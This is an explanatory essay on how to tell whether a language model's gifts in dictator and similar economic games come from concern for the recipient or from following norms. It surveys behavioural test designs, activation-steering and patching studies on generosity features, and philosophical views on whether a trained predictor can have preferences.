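Some givers want to be the one who gives, an attitude economists call warm glow. *Testing motives for charitable giving* (Deb, Gazzale and Kotchen, 2014) distinguishes three types of donor to a public good, such as a charity, by what their utility depends on besides their own consumption. A pure altruist's utility depends on the total that everyone gives, a warm-glow giver's on their own gift, and an impure altruist's on both.

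Andreoni and Miller used a utility function in which the giver values its own payoff and the amount passed, and they called it altruistic. Deb and colleagues note that economists studying charity call this function warm glow. In the dictator game, the recipient usually starts with nothing, so the amount it receives equals the amount it ends up with. When that is true, varying the price of giving and testing choices for consistency can't separate altruism from warm glow.

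Rule-following and concern for the recipient lead to different choices once the recipient has another source of income. The next table shows how many tokens four kinds of chooser pass when they have 100 to divide, each worth one point to whoever holds it. The warm-glow giver maximises √k + 0.93√g, where k is the number of tokens it keeps and g is the number it passes. The caring chooser maximises √k + 0.93√r, where r is the recipient's final payoff.

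| Version | Passes half its tokens | Makes final payoffs equal | Warm-glow giver | Caring chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 50 | 50 | 46 | 46 |
| Tokens passed are deleted | 50 | 100 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient gets 50 points whatever is passed | 50 | 50 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient starts with 40 extra points | 50 | 30 | 46 | 25 |
| Experimenter first moves 40 points from giver to recipient | 30 | 10 | 28 | 6 |

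In the second version, the equaliser absurdly passes everything, because the players' payoffs are equal only when both have nothing. The last version is the most informative. The experimenter has already given the recipient most of what the caring chooser would have given, so the caring chooser adds only 6 tokens and the recipient again ends with about 46 points. Economists call this drop in giving crowding out. The warm-glow giver passes 28 tokens on top of the experimenter's gift, which leaves the recipient with 68 points.

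Deb and colleagues tested these motives by having people divide tokens between themselves and a local charity after seeing what others had given from the same budget. Impure altruism explained the choices better than pure altruism or warm glow alone. Models in which people also compared their donations or spending with others' explained them better still. Since human givers mix motives, a language model that learned from human text probably will too, so its results should fall between the columns.

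### An equal split that leaves the recipient worse off

A researcher can also set up a choice where following an equality norm hurts the recipient. If a model chooses between 50 points each and 50 for itself with 90 for the recipient, choosing the equal split gains the model nothing and leaves the recipient with 40 fewer points.

Choosing an equal split over one that gives the model less than the recipient doesn't prove that the model is following a rule, because it may dislike being behind. That dislike is an other-regarding preference, although not a kind one. A choice between 40 points each and 70 for the model with 60 for the recipient helps to separate the two explanations. The unequal option is much better for both players, so a mild dislike of inequality would not stop a model from choosing it. A model that still takes 40 each is probably following the rule even though it leaves both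 players worse off.

A model might choose the unequal option in both pairs because it picks whichever option has the larger total. To check, the researcher can keep the numbers the same but have the recipient's points go to nobody. If the model still favours the larger total, it is only adding up numbers.

### Offering a way out

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson studied a similar problem in people who help someone in distress. They may want to end the other person's suffering or to escape the discomfort of watching it. Batson's experiments gave some participants an easy way to leave. Leaving ends the discomfort but does nothing for the sufferer, so participants who help mainly for their own relief should help less when leaving is easy. Participants who felt strong empathy mostly kept helping even when they could easily leave.

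A dictator game can also include an exit. Krupka and Weber reanalysed an experiment in which dictators could take the full $10 without playing, in which case the other person never learned about the game. The payoffs were the same as if the dictator had played and kept everything, but raters scored leaving at −0.07 and keeping everything at −0.80. With the exit available, average sharing fell by about half.

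Their appropriateness ratings show why. Suppose a dictator cares only about money and appropriateness, and values one unit of appropriateness at $4. Sharing equally scores 5 + 4 × 0.87 = 8.48 and keeping everything scores 10 − 4 × 0.80 = 6.80, so this dictator shares when leaving isn't an option. Leaving scores 10 − 4 × 0.07 = 9.72, so the dictator leaves when it is. A dictator who shares because the recipient would otherwise have nothing has no reason to leave, since leaving also gives the recipient nothing.

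For a model, the exit could be a button that lets it end the task and keep the points, with a note that the other player will not find out. If the model gives 50 when there is no button but presses the button when there is one, its gift probably depended on how keeping the points would look.

### Choices that may not count

*Social preferences or sacred values* (Chen and Schonger, 2022) develops a formal method for detecting people who care about the decision itself, not only its consequences. The method assumes that someone who cares only about consequences always prefers better odds of a better outcome.

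A researcher can apply this assumption by making a choice count only some of the time. In the ordinary gift from the first table, suppose the model's choice takes effect with probability p and a fixed division applies otherwise. The gain from choosing B becomes p × (40w − 10) + v. If v is zero, p changes the size of the gain but not its sign, so the model makes the same choice whether it counts always or one time in a hundred.

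If w is zero and v is 2, the gain from giving is 2 − 10p. Such a model keeps its points when the choice is certain to count, but gives once p falls below 0.2, because the expected loss of points is then smaller than the value it places on looking proper. Giving only when the gift is unlikely to be carried out is therefore a sign of norm-following. A strong norm-follower gives at every p, as a caring model does, so the test is informative only if the model's choice changes with p.

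### Free information about the recipient

Someone who cares about the recipient has a reason to find out what the recipient will get. Suppose option A gives the model 60 points and option B gives it 50. A hidden coin flip decides whether the recipient gets 10 points under A and 50 under B, or the reverse. The model can look at the result before choosing, without giving up any points.

If the caring model, with w = 0.5, doesn't look, it chooses A, for an expected score of 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 75. If it looks, it chooses B in the first case and scores 75, and it chooses A in the second and scores 85. Looking raises the model's expected score by 5 points, although its own average payoff falls from 60 to 55. If the recipient's two payoffs differed by 80 points instead of 40, looking would raise the expected score by 15. A selfish model gains nothing from looking and takes A.

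Whether the rule-follower looks depends on how people judge ignorance. Suppose raters rate an informed choice 0.5 if it helps the recipient more and −0.5 if it helps less, and rate a choice made in ignorance N. With v = 20, the rule-follower scores 65 on average if it looks and 60 + 20N if it takes A without looking. It therefore looks if N is below 0.25 and leaves the result hidden if N is higher. Many people do leave it hidden, which lets them take the larger payoff without knowing whether they have harmed anyone. Psychologists and economists call this moral wiggle room.

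Looking is weak evidence that a language model cares about the recipient, because a model trained to be thorough may open whatever it is offered. The model also has to use what it finds, by choosing whichever option helps the recipient. Deducting a few points for looking makes the test harder to pass by habit. The caring model would give up as many as 5 points to look in the first version and 15 in the second, where the recipient has more to lose. A habit of thoroughness would not explain that increase.

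Hua (2026), in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, has planned the closest study with a language model. The model can reveal the other party's payoffs for free before choosing. In a control condition, all payoffs go to the model, so the information has no moral relevance. Hua plans 40 runs per condition, rising to 80 if conditions differ by at least 10 percentage points or the pattern is unclear.

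Hua plans to test whether a model avoids information the way people do, and predicts that it won't. That result would not show concern for others, because a model that always looks, even when only its own payoff is involved, would also confirm the prediction. Evidence of concern would require the model to look more often when another party is affected, and free information can't reveal that difference if the model looks every time anyway. The study's registry entry, last updated on 30 April 2026, lists it as in development, with an end date of 31 December.

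### Changing who is on the other side

Studies of models have mostly varied who the other party is rather than whether it benefits. Araujo and Uhlig had six models play the ultimatum game with $10 to $10,000 to divide. The model proposed a split either for itself or as adviser to a user, and the responder was either a person or another AI system. In separate prompts, the models gave the smallest share that the responder should accept. The table shows the average shares in per cent. Its last two columns show changes in the offer, in percentage points, after allowing for the size of the sum.

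| Model | Average offer | Least acceptable share | Change if the responder is a person | Change if the model advises a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1 | 16.5 | +27.2 | −12.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2 | 11.8 | −23.6 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 | +6.8 | −10.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.9 | 36.3 | +12.9 | −5.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.1 | 10.0 | −1.8 | −71.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.3 | 46.7 | +6.6 | +0.9 |

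Four models reliably offered people more than they offered AI systems. This could mean that they care more about people, but people are also known for refusing low offers, so a proposer who wanted only money would offer them more too. Gemma offered AI systems more than it offered people, and the small differences for Llama-3.3-70B could be due to chance.

On average, all six models offered more than the smallest share they considered acceptable. They might have done so out of concern for the responder, or out of caution because they didn't know the least the responder would accept. The models' reasoning about refusals points more towards caution. Even when they mentioned fairness, it was usually as a way to get the offer accepted, and Mistral advised one user to keep $1 of $10 and offer $9 to an AI system. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived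 at its offer.

Llama-3.3-70B's offers depended mostly on whose money it was. It offered an AI system about 92 per cent of $10 when playing for itself, and roughly 72 percentage points less when advising a person. Concern for the responder would not disappear because the money belonged to someone else, unless the model cared much more about the user than about the responder. More likely, it put little value on its own payoff and tried to protect the user's money, as an assistant would.

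Running the same four prompts as dictator games would remove the threat of refusal and make the comparison between human and AI recipients much easier to interpret. The comparison still wouldn't show that benefit to the recipient matters to the models, because they may have learned that generosity is more proper towards people than towards AIs.

No published study of a language model appears to have deleted the tokens passed, compensated the recipient in advance or added a silent exit to the dictator game. No one appears to have completed a test of whether a model seeks information for a recipient's sake, either. Most of these designs require changing only a sentence or two of a standard prompt.

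### Caring people follow norms too

One might object that this separation is artificial, because people who care about others also follow rules. They keep promises, tip waiters and split bills evenly, and we don't usually take this as a sign that they don't care.

Evidence on people supports separating rule-following from concern for the recipient. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) uses a utility function with separate terms for unequal payoffs and for morality. The moral term is the payoff the chooser would get if the other player used the same strategy. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a function with both kinds of term explained people's choices better than a function with only one kind.

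But the score at the start of this section allows for both motives, so a v above zero isn't evidence against concern for the recipient. To test for that concern, we need to check whether w stays above zero once the score includes the norm. The right set of choices would reveal both weights in a model with w = 0.25 and v = 10. The tests only cast doubt on inferring a positive w from an ordinary gift.

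A subtler objection is that norms often express concern for others. People may have come to approve of equal splits because equal splits usually help whoever has less, so a model that has learned the norm may have learned the concern along with it. If so, the model should depart from the norm when following it stops helping. A person who splits equally out of concern would let a friend have 90 points instead of 50 if their own share stayed at 50. A model that still chooses 50 each, and isn't simply averse to having less than the other player, has learned the norm without the concern behind it.

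These tests can't distinguish a caring model from one that follows certain rules, such as "Give up a little whenever it helps someone else a lot". Both would keep the points in the compensated game, where giving them up helps nobody. They would also pick the helpful act in the unequal split and, once the coin flip is known, in the information test. Under the behavioural definition, the rule-following model has an other-regarding preference, because its choices depend on what others receive.

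## Tracing giving to causes inside the model

Choices alone can't show whether a model works out what the recipient will get or follows many separate rules that produce the same gifts. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can try to find out by looking for a quantity that varies with the recipient's payoff, then changing that quantity and checking whether the gift changes too.

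A network can hold information it doesn't use, so finding the quantity inside it doesn't show that the quantity affects its choices. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the predecessor of the model that gave away $46.40, read 100 Prisoner's Dilemma prompts with two kinds of history for the other player. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell the two histories apart without error at every layer, which was easy because they had nothing in common. But the model's most likely move was to defect on all 100 prompts, whichever history it had read.

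### Features, patching and steering

Llama-3.1-8B processes text in 32 stages, called layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. Single activations are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated computations.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite such a list as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed pattern of 4,096 numbers, and a strength, which is how much of that pattern the list contains. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as sadness. Zhang and colleagues used autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B that have 64 features for every number in the list, or about 8.4 million over the 32 layers.

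In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy selected activations from one run into the other. The prompt and parameters of the receiving run stay the same, so any change in its answer must come from the copied values. Steering uses a single run, in which researchers add a multiple of a fixed pattern f to the activations h while the model answers, so that h becomes h + αf. α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model the opposite way.

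### From two adjectives to 2,048 features

To find features connected with giving, Zhang and colleagues compared Llama's activations under two prompts that differed only in the word "generous" or "selfish". The model gave an average of 49.1 per cent under the generous prompt and 22.1 per cent under the selfish one. The researchers took the activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the model writes its number, and subtracted the selfish activations from the generous ones. They scored each feature by the dot product of this difference with the feature's direction, so a high score meant that the feature accounted for much of the difference.

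They repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts, which changed the sum to $20, $70 or $128, reworded the task, or used "prosocial" and "egoistic" as the adjectives. They kept only features that ranked among the strongest in their layer for all nine pairs and always pointed the same way. The top 2,048 of these, about 0.024 per cent of the dictionary, were concentrated in the middle layers, peaking around layer 20.

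Zhang and colleagues then sorted the features by the kinds of question that activated them. They used three benchmarks of quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive, and three of multi-step reasoning, such as school mathematics. They found 327 quick-judgment features and 328 reasoning features, which they call "System 1" and "System 2". The other 1,393 did not clearly favor either kind or were rarely active.

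Patching showed that some of these features affect the gift. When the researchers copied the reasoning features' values from the selfish run into the generous one, the average gift fell by 10.3 percentage points. Copying the quick-judgment features lowered it by 1.0 point, and copying a random set of the same size from the remaining features lowered it by 0.6. Copying values the other way raised gifts under the selfish prompt in a similar pattern. The gap between the two prompts is 27 points, so the reasoning features alone account for a little over a third of it.

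To steer the model, Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 sorted features into one pattern per layer and added it under the neutral prompt, with no adjective. Gifts moved towards an even split when α was positive and towards nothing when it was negative, and larger values had larger effects. The same pattern also changed choices in other games:

- In dictator games where each dollar given up became 25 cents or $4 for the recipient, positive steering raised gifts and negative steering lowered them.
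- In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised both the proposer's offers and the smallest offer the responder would accept.
- In a public goods game with three other players, it raised contributions.
- In the trust game, where the partner receives three times what the model sends and may return some, the model sent 16.4 per cent of its money without steering, 43.2 per cent with α at 1 and 2.8 per cent with α at −1.

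As a placebo test, they steered the model while it answered three short puzzles that also have whole-number answers, such as finding the price of a ball that costs $10 less than a bat when the two together cost $12. Steering hardly changed the answers.

### What the features might encode

This is good evidence that the features influence how much Llama gives, but much weaker evidence that they carry information about what the recipient gets. The recipient's payoff per dollar was the same in both prompts of every pair, so the method could not select features based on whether they respond to it. It selected features that distinguish a generous character from a selfish one, and copying them may just transfer the character. Varying the adjectives helps ensure that the result doesn't depend on a particular word, but all of the adjectives still describe a role.

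Zhang and colleagues looked at which words each feature makes more likely as the next token. One of the reasoning features in layer 23 most strongly promotes "split" and "50", and another in layer 28 promotes "zero" and "0". The activations came from the point where the model was about to write a number, so features like these may simply promote an answer that earlier layers had already chosen. We would also expect the reasoning group to include a feature for halving quantities, because school mathematics problems activate that group.

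The clearest hint comes from the model's play as responder in the ultimatum game. Refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing, so a responder who cared more about the proposer's payoff would accept smaller offers. Positive steering made the model demand more, which fits a stronger attachment to equal splits. That attachment could be either a rule or a dislike of inequality. The dictator game results also fit this explanation. If steering increased the weight w in the score √k + w√r, where k is the model's payoff and r the recipient's, strong steering should push gifts well past half. At a weight of 1.5, for example, the model would give $69 out of $100. Zhang and colleagues instead describe a shift towards the even split.

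The effect carried over to other games, which counts against a reflex tied to the wording of one prompt. But all these games asked for a whole number out of $20 or $100, so a pattern that pushed answers towards the middle of the range would also raise low investments and contributions. Sending money in the trust game can also be selfish, because the model profits if the partner returns more than a third of what arrives.

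The puzzles can't rule out a pull towards the middle, because each has one correct answer, and a pull that sways an open choice may be too weak to change that answer. Dividing $100 between today and next year, or between a safe and a risky asset, would be a stricter placebo, since these tasks have the same format as the giving task but no recipient. Zhang and colleagues steered the model on both, but they treated them as further decisions that might share a mechanism with giving rather than as placebos, and they plotted the results without discussing them.

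The games with multipliers could distinguish a pull towards half from greater concern for the recipient. A strong pull towards half would bring gifts close to 50 at both multipliers. Greater concern, such as a rise in w from 0.93 to 1.2, would keep them far apart, at about 26 when a dollar becomes 25 cents and 85 when it becomes $4. The useful result is therefore the difference between the two steered gifts, and we learn little from a rise in each.

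### Other attempts to steer generosity

Other researchers have also changed how much models give by intervening on their activations, and most started from a contrast between characters. Cook and colleagues compared prompts describing a "rationally optimizing agent" with prompts describing a "fair and equitable agent" in a currency trading game. The resulting pattern moved offers in the ordinary dictator game towards zero or towards half, depending on its sign. Even Gemma 3, which otherwise gave nothing, made more equal offers when they applied the pattern at extreme strength. Steering can produce giving that a model doesn't normally show, so a successful intervention doesn't establish what causes the model's ordinary choices.

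Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built their pattern from answers to 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers. They had Qwen 2.5-7B answer each one under instructions to be altruistic or not, and averaged the difference in activations. Adding the pattern at a strength of 3 raised the model's average gift in the dictator game from $15 to $55. Moving from moral dilemmas to a game is a bigger step than moving from one game to another, and a gift above half is hard to explain as a pull towards an even split. But the contrast again came from assigned attitudes. When they subtracted the pattern, gifts fell slightly at first, then rose again when the strength went below −2, so the model has no single scale from selfish to generous.

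Sun and Zhang also built a pattern for expecting altruism from others. It changed the model's predictions about other players more than the pattern for the model's own altruism did. Steering with each pattern separately in the trust game would help show whether a model that sends more money cares more about its partner or expects more back.

A label such as "altruism" can also mean opposite things in different studies. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the responder in the ultimatum game. They trained a classifier on the model's activations, labeling every accepted offer as high altruism and every rejected offer as low, then steered along its direction. More "altruism" therefore meant accepting smaller offers, whereas Zhang and colleagues' generous direction made the responder demand more.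 A selfish responder also accepts any offer above zero, so Fan and colleagues' label can't distinguish altruism from greed.

They also boosted a feature that a published dictionary had already labelled as altruism. It was not among the model's most active features in the unsteered game, which is another reason to distinguish what can change a choice from what normally produces it. To test what normally produces a choice, researchers can remove a direction from the activations and see whether the behaviour disappears. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method alongside changes to the output. Negative steering is a poor substitute because it adds selfishness instead of removing the generous signal.

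A steering result should also depend on the strength and sign of the intervention. Ma (2025), in *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation*, computed a pattern for a female persona in Llama-3.1-8B and added it at 61 strengths in each of 31 layers. In 320 of the 1,891 combinations, the persona had a statistically reliable effect on whether the model gave anything. The effect was positive in 315 of these, even though many of the strengths were negative, and it was almost uncorrelated with strength. The intervention therefore wasn't controlling how much the persona influenced giving. The effect of Zhang and colleagues' steering does depend on strength and sign.

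### Changing only the recipient's payoff

None of these studies changed an internal variable for the recipient's payoff while leaving everything else alone. That experiment would test the claim directly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a similar experiment on Othello-GPT, a small network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers added a pattern that flipped one tile from "yours" to "mine" in the network's internal record of the board, then compared its predicted moves before and after.

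The simplest setting for studying a model that gives is a choice between two fixed options, because the recipient's possible payoffs are then set before the model chooses. Suppose option A gives the model 60 points and the recipient 10, and option B gives each of them 50. The researchers write many such choices, varying the two players' payoffs, their total and the order of the options independently. They then train a classifier or a regression on the activations to find a direction that tracks only the recipient's payoff under B.

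*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to this, using Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. It estimated how much each model favoured various tasks from its choices between pairs, and trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks to predict those values from activations. It then tested whether the probe's direction predicted choices about new tasks, whether activations along it changed when the model's evaluation of a task changed, and whether steering along it changed the model's choices. But that direction represents an option's overall value, and a test of giving needs only the part of that value that depends on the recipient.

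The researchers then use the direction to change the internal variable for the recipient's payoff to 10 or 90, while the text of B still lists 50 points. A utility function fitted to the model's earlier choices predicts the effect. For example, √k + 0.93√r scores B 2.96 higher than A when the recipient gets 50. The table shows B's predicted lead over A for three kinds of chooser.

| Recipient's payoff under B, inside the model | 10 | 50 (no edit) | 90 |
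|---|---|---|---|
| Score √k + 0.93√r: lead of B over A | −0.67 | 2.96 | 5.21 |
| Equaliser: how much smaller the gap between players is under B | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Generous role or habit that ignores the payoff | No change | – | No change |

The first chooser should switch from B to A when the variable falls below about 15. It should favour B more strongly when the variable rises to 90, whereas the equaliser should favour B less. Buchanan and Foster show that when a model must answer with a single token, its choices follow a standard economic model in which the log-odds of B over A are proportional to the difference in score, so lowering the variable to 10 should move the log-odds about 1.6 times as far as raising it to 90. A general push towards generosity would be very unlikely to produce this ratio.

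Researchers can also compare the effect of editing the recipient's payoff inside the model with the effect of a prompt that really lists 10 or 90 points. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) made this comparison for models' internal beliefs about hidden facts in games. Steering the beliefs changed the models' actions, but much less than making the facts true did. If editing the payoff had a similarly small effect, either most of the model's response to the payoff would come through some other route, or the researchers would have found only part of the variable that represents it.

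To interpret the result, the researchers need to know that the edit worked. They can ask the edited model what each player would get under B. It should answer 50 for itself and 10 for the recipient. If it does but still chooses B as often as before, its choice doesn't depend on the variable. If it answers 10 for both players, the edit changed more than the recipient's payoff. A change of the same size in a random direction should have little effect on the answers or the choice.

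Llama-3.1-8B may be too weak for this experiment. In Ma's version of the dictator game, it correctly stated what both players would end up with in only 571 of 1,000 trials, and a model that gets the recipient's payoff wrong so often may not hold a clean variable for it. Models that write out their reasoning are also hard to test this way, because they can reread the original 50 in the prompt after the edit. Researchers would first have to find where in the reasoning the payoff matters. The method in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) might help. It translates activations at each point of the reasoning into the words they make more likely, including ideas that the model never writes down.

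A first version could use Zhang and colleagues' method with different prompts. Their prompts include dictator games with multipliers from 0.1 to 10, so instead of contrasting two adjectives, a researcher could contrast a prompt where each dollar given becomes 25 cents for the recipient with one where it becomes $4. Features found this way might respond only to the printed number. A second pair of prompts that applies the same multipliers to the dollars the model keeps would identify those features, so the researcher could discard them before changing anything in the model.

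## Whether a trained predictor can have preferences as opposed to norms

Suppose a model's gifts track the recipient's payoff however the price of giving, the wording and the setting change, and editing the network's internal representation of that payoff changes the gifts too. Many people would still say that the model has no preferences, because its developers trained it to predict text. Some philosophers would answer that the right dispositions are enough for it to have preferences. Researchers who see a model as playing a character would say that the preference belongs to the character. An economist might reject the distinction between norms and preferences, because a model that has learned to split equally evidently prefers equal splits.

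### A system that only predicts text

Leng and Yuan come closest to denying that a trained predictor can have preferences. They use "altruism" only as a label for a statistical pattern, and they put "reasoning" in quotation marks when they discuss the steps a model writes before answering. But they also found that these steps predict what models choose. Across eight models, a generous choice was more likely when the steps mentioned fairness, altruism or cooperation, and less likely when they mentioned self-interest or competition.

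Their caution rules out less than it seems to. In the weakest of the three senses of "genuine", an other-regarding preference requires only that gifts reliably vary with the recipient's payoff.

A more sweeping argument is that a system trained only to predict the next word can't represent the people and money it writes about, let alone care about them. Emily Bender and her co-authors gave this argument its usual name, "stochastic parrots", in 2021. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that people also learn from statistical patterns, and nobody concludes that people understand nothing. They add that keeping track of the world may help a system predict text about it. Their main example is Othello-GPT, the small network that learned from lists of moves. A classifier given only the network's activations identified whether each square was black, white or blank,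 with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The network did equally well in games that began with an opening left out of its training data.

In the same way, a network that predicts texts about people dividing money would predict better if it tracked how much each person ends up with. But tracking those amounts isn't the same as caring about them, since predicting what a miser does next also requires tracking what the other person gets. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this distinction. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but they leave open whether models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They call the evidence from games suggestive.

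### Prediction and choice share a formula

The last step in producing a token makes it harder to separate predicting from choosing. The network gives every token a score, called a logit, and the program turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Raising the temperature τ makes the output more random. If "A" has a logit of 2, "B" has a logit of 1 and all other tokens have far lower logits, the model prints "A" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88 per cent of the time at 0.5.

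Economists use the same formula for people. In a random utility model, a person's utility for each option is the sum of a fixed part and a random shock, and the person takes the option with the highest sum. Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax is exactly such a model, with utilities

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

where the shocks εᵢ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. Each shock falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

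To see why, suppose token i's shock is s. Token i then beats token j if εⱼ is below (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ + s. Because the shocks are independent, the probability that i beats every other token is the product of the probabilities that it beats each one. Averaging this product over all values of s, and substituting t = exp(−s), gives the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/K, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ). Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(uᵢ/τ) gives the softmax formula.

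Economists have to estimate the fixed part of a person's utility from their choices, but they can read a model's directly from its logits if its parameters are public. The model's shock is the randomness that the program adds when it picks a token.

The identity holds wherever the logits come from, so it doesn't settle whether a predictor can have preferences. It holds for an untrained network that prints gibberish, and for a trained one that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", though nobody would say that the model prefers Paris to Rome. Any set of probabilities has matching utilities, which we can find by setting uᵢ = τ ln P(i). So for a single prompt, a utility function over gifts only restates how likely the model is to print each number. Predicting the next token is compatible with maximising a utility, but this is true of every predictor, including those that have no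 preferences in any interesting sense.

Evidence of a preference has to come from comparing a model's answers across prompts. Suppose a researcher offers three divisions of money, A, B and C, two at a time in three separate prompts. If a single utility function covers all three, the log-odds must add up. For example, log-odds of 1.2 for A over B and 0.5 for B over C require 1.7 for A over C. The model's answers can fail this test, because the three prompts produce three numbers and the utility function has only two differences to fit them. When one prompt lists all three divisions, the log-odds always add up, because the model scores every option at once.

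To compare prompts, Buchanan and Foster assume that each logit equals κV + ζ. V is the utility of the option, κ is a scale that stays the same in every prompt, and ζ shifts all the options in one prompt equally, so it cancels out. For an other-regarding preference, V would have to depend on what each player receives and stay the same when only the wording changes. The tests of price, wording and new settings all check restrictions like these. A model that gives more when the currency is called "BTC" than when it is called "Bitcoin" violates the restriction on wording, even though softmax describes its answer to each prompt perfectly.

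### Desire as a disposition

Philosophers who define desire by behaviour could accept that a model that passed such tests has desires. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reviews several of these theories. On Robert Stalnaker's account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. So in the dictator game, a model that reads a multiplier backwards may pass the wrong number of tokens and still want the recipient to gain, provided its gift would have served that aim if the multiplier had been what the model believed.

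Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent with those beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that this view allows very simple creatures to have them, and that it requires neither consciousness nor intelligence. Taken loosely, it might even include a thermometer, so Dennett adds that beliefs and desires must explain the system better than a description of it as a physical object or an artefact would.

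This condition works well for models that give. If a model always passes half of its tokens, the rule "halve the number" explains its gifts as well as any desire does, and more simply. If another model passes half in the ordinary game, passes more when the recipient gains more, and passes nothing when the tokens are destroyed, its behaviour is hard to describe briefly without mentioning what the recipient gets.

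Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have desires on most leading theories. A language agent is a program that calls on a language model and keeps records of memories, goals and plans in plain English. In one simulated town, an agent whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited all the residents, asked them what they would like to do and planned the party around their answers. The written goal acts like a desire. A model that answers a single dictator question has no such record, so the argument applies to it only if the network itself has the right dispositions.

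Other theories require more. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about, so a system without conscious experience would have no desires. Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to seek something from being genuinely attracted to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to an action if it chose the action by reasoning about how to achieve its goals. On this view, a model that decided what to give by working out what the recipient would receive could count as genuinely attracted to giving, but one that halved numbers out of habit would not.

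### Models trained on a stated utility function

We can compare these positions on models whose intended preferences we know. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two copies of GPT-4o, each on a different utility function. The selfish function is the player's own expected payoff. The moral one is

U = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own expected payoff if the other player used the same strategy

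with κ set to 0.5. The last term represents Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

Lu and colleagues gave each copy of GPT-4o 400 examples of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice. They worked out the best strategy under the copy's assigned function and wrote it down with the reasoning. Fine-tuning adjusted the copy's parameters to reproduce these answers.

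They tested the models on six versions each of this game, the trust game and the ultimatum game. The table shows what the models did when they moved second, where a selfish player doesn't have to guess what the other player will do. The last column comes from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

| Choice when moving second | Selfish player | GPT-4o | Selfish training | Moral training | People |
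|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator, Prisoner's Dilemma | Never | 98% | 0% | 89% | 31% |
| Returns money to an investor, trust game | Never | 95% | 55% | 88% | 33% |
| Accepts an unequal offer, ultimatum game | Always | 92% | 56% | 49% | 91% |

The selfish training, which used the Prisoner's Dilemma, had the intended effect on second movers in that game but only a partial effect in the other two games. In the trust game, the model returned money 77 per cent of the time when keeping it would have given the model 90 points and the investor 10, and 33 per cent of the time when keeping it would have given them 80 and 20. A selfish player would keep the money in both cases. In the ultimatum game, the model always refused an offer of 15 points, although refusing left it with 10.

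The moral model also departed from its function. Lu and colleagues explain that a Kantian player in the ultimatum game would offer an unequal split and accept any offer. Their moral model always offered an equal split and refused half of the unequal offers.

Lu and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The selfish model should have had no dislike of being ahead of the other player, but its estimated dislike was 0.22, close to people's 0.24. The moral model's estimated κ was 0.41, near its target of 0.5, but its estimated dislike of being ahead was 0.44, even though its training function contained no such term. They stress that such estimates describe behaviour within an assumed formula and should not be taken as the model's true internal preferences.

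Two further tests did not use these games. In one, the models imagined riding in a self-driving car that must sacrifice either its passengers or 20 pedestrians. The selfish model's willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives averaged 87.5 out of 100 when the other passenger was a co-worker, but 20 when it was a family member. Lu and colleagues interpret this as self-interest. But the model's own life was at stake in both cases, and its training function had no term for relatives. The model also showed almost no interest in buying a car that protects its passengers.

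In the other test, two copies of a model set prices as rival sellers. If each seller maximised its own profit in a single round, both would charge 1.47, while a monopolist would charge 1.93. A seller that followed the moral function should charge more than 1.47, because if both sellers charged the same price, each would earn the most at 1.93. The moral models instead set the lowest prices of the three models, often slightly below 1.47 when the prompt encouraged competition. The test had only three runs per condition, but the low prices look more like what people expect of a decent seller than what the formula recommends.

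On the dispositional account, neither copy simply has the preference that its trainers wrote down. Someone who treats "selfish" as a label for a pattern in the model's choices would reach the same conclusion, because the label predicts those choices well in one game and poorly elsewhere. The two sides agree on the results of these experiments and disagree about the word "preference".

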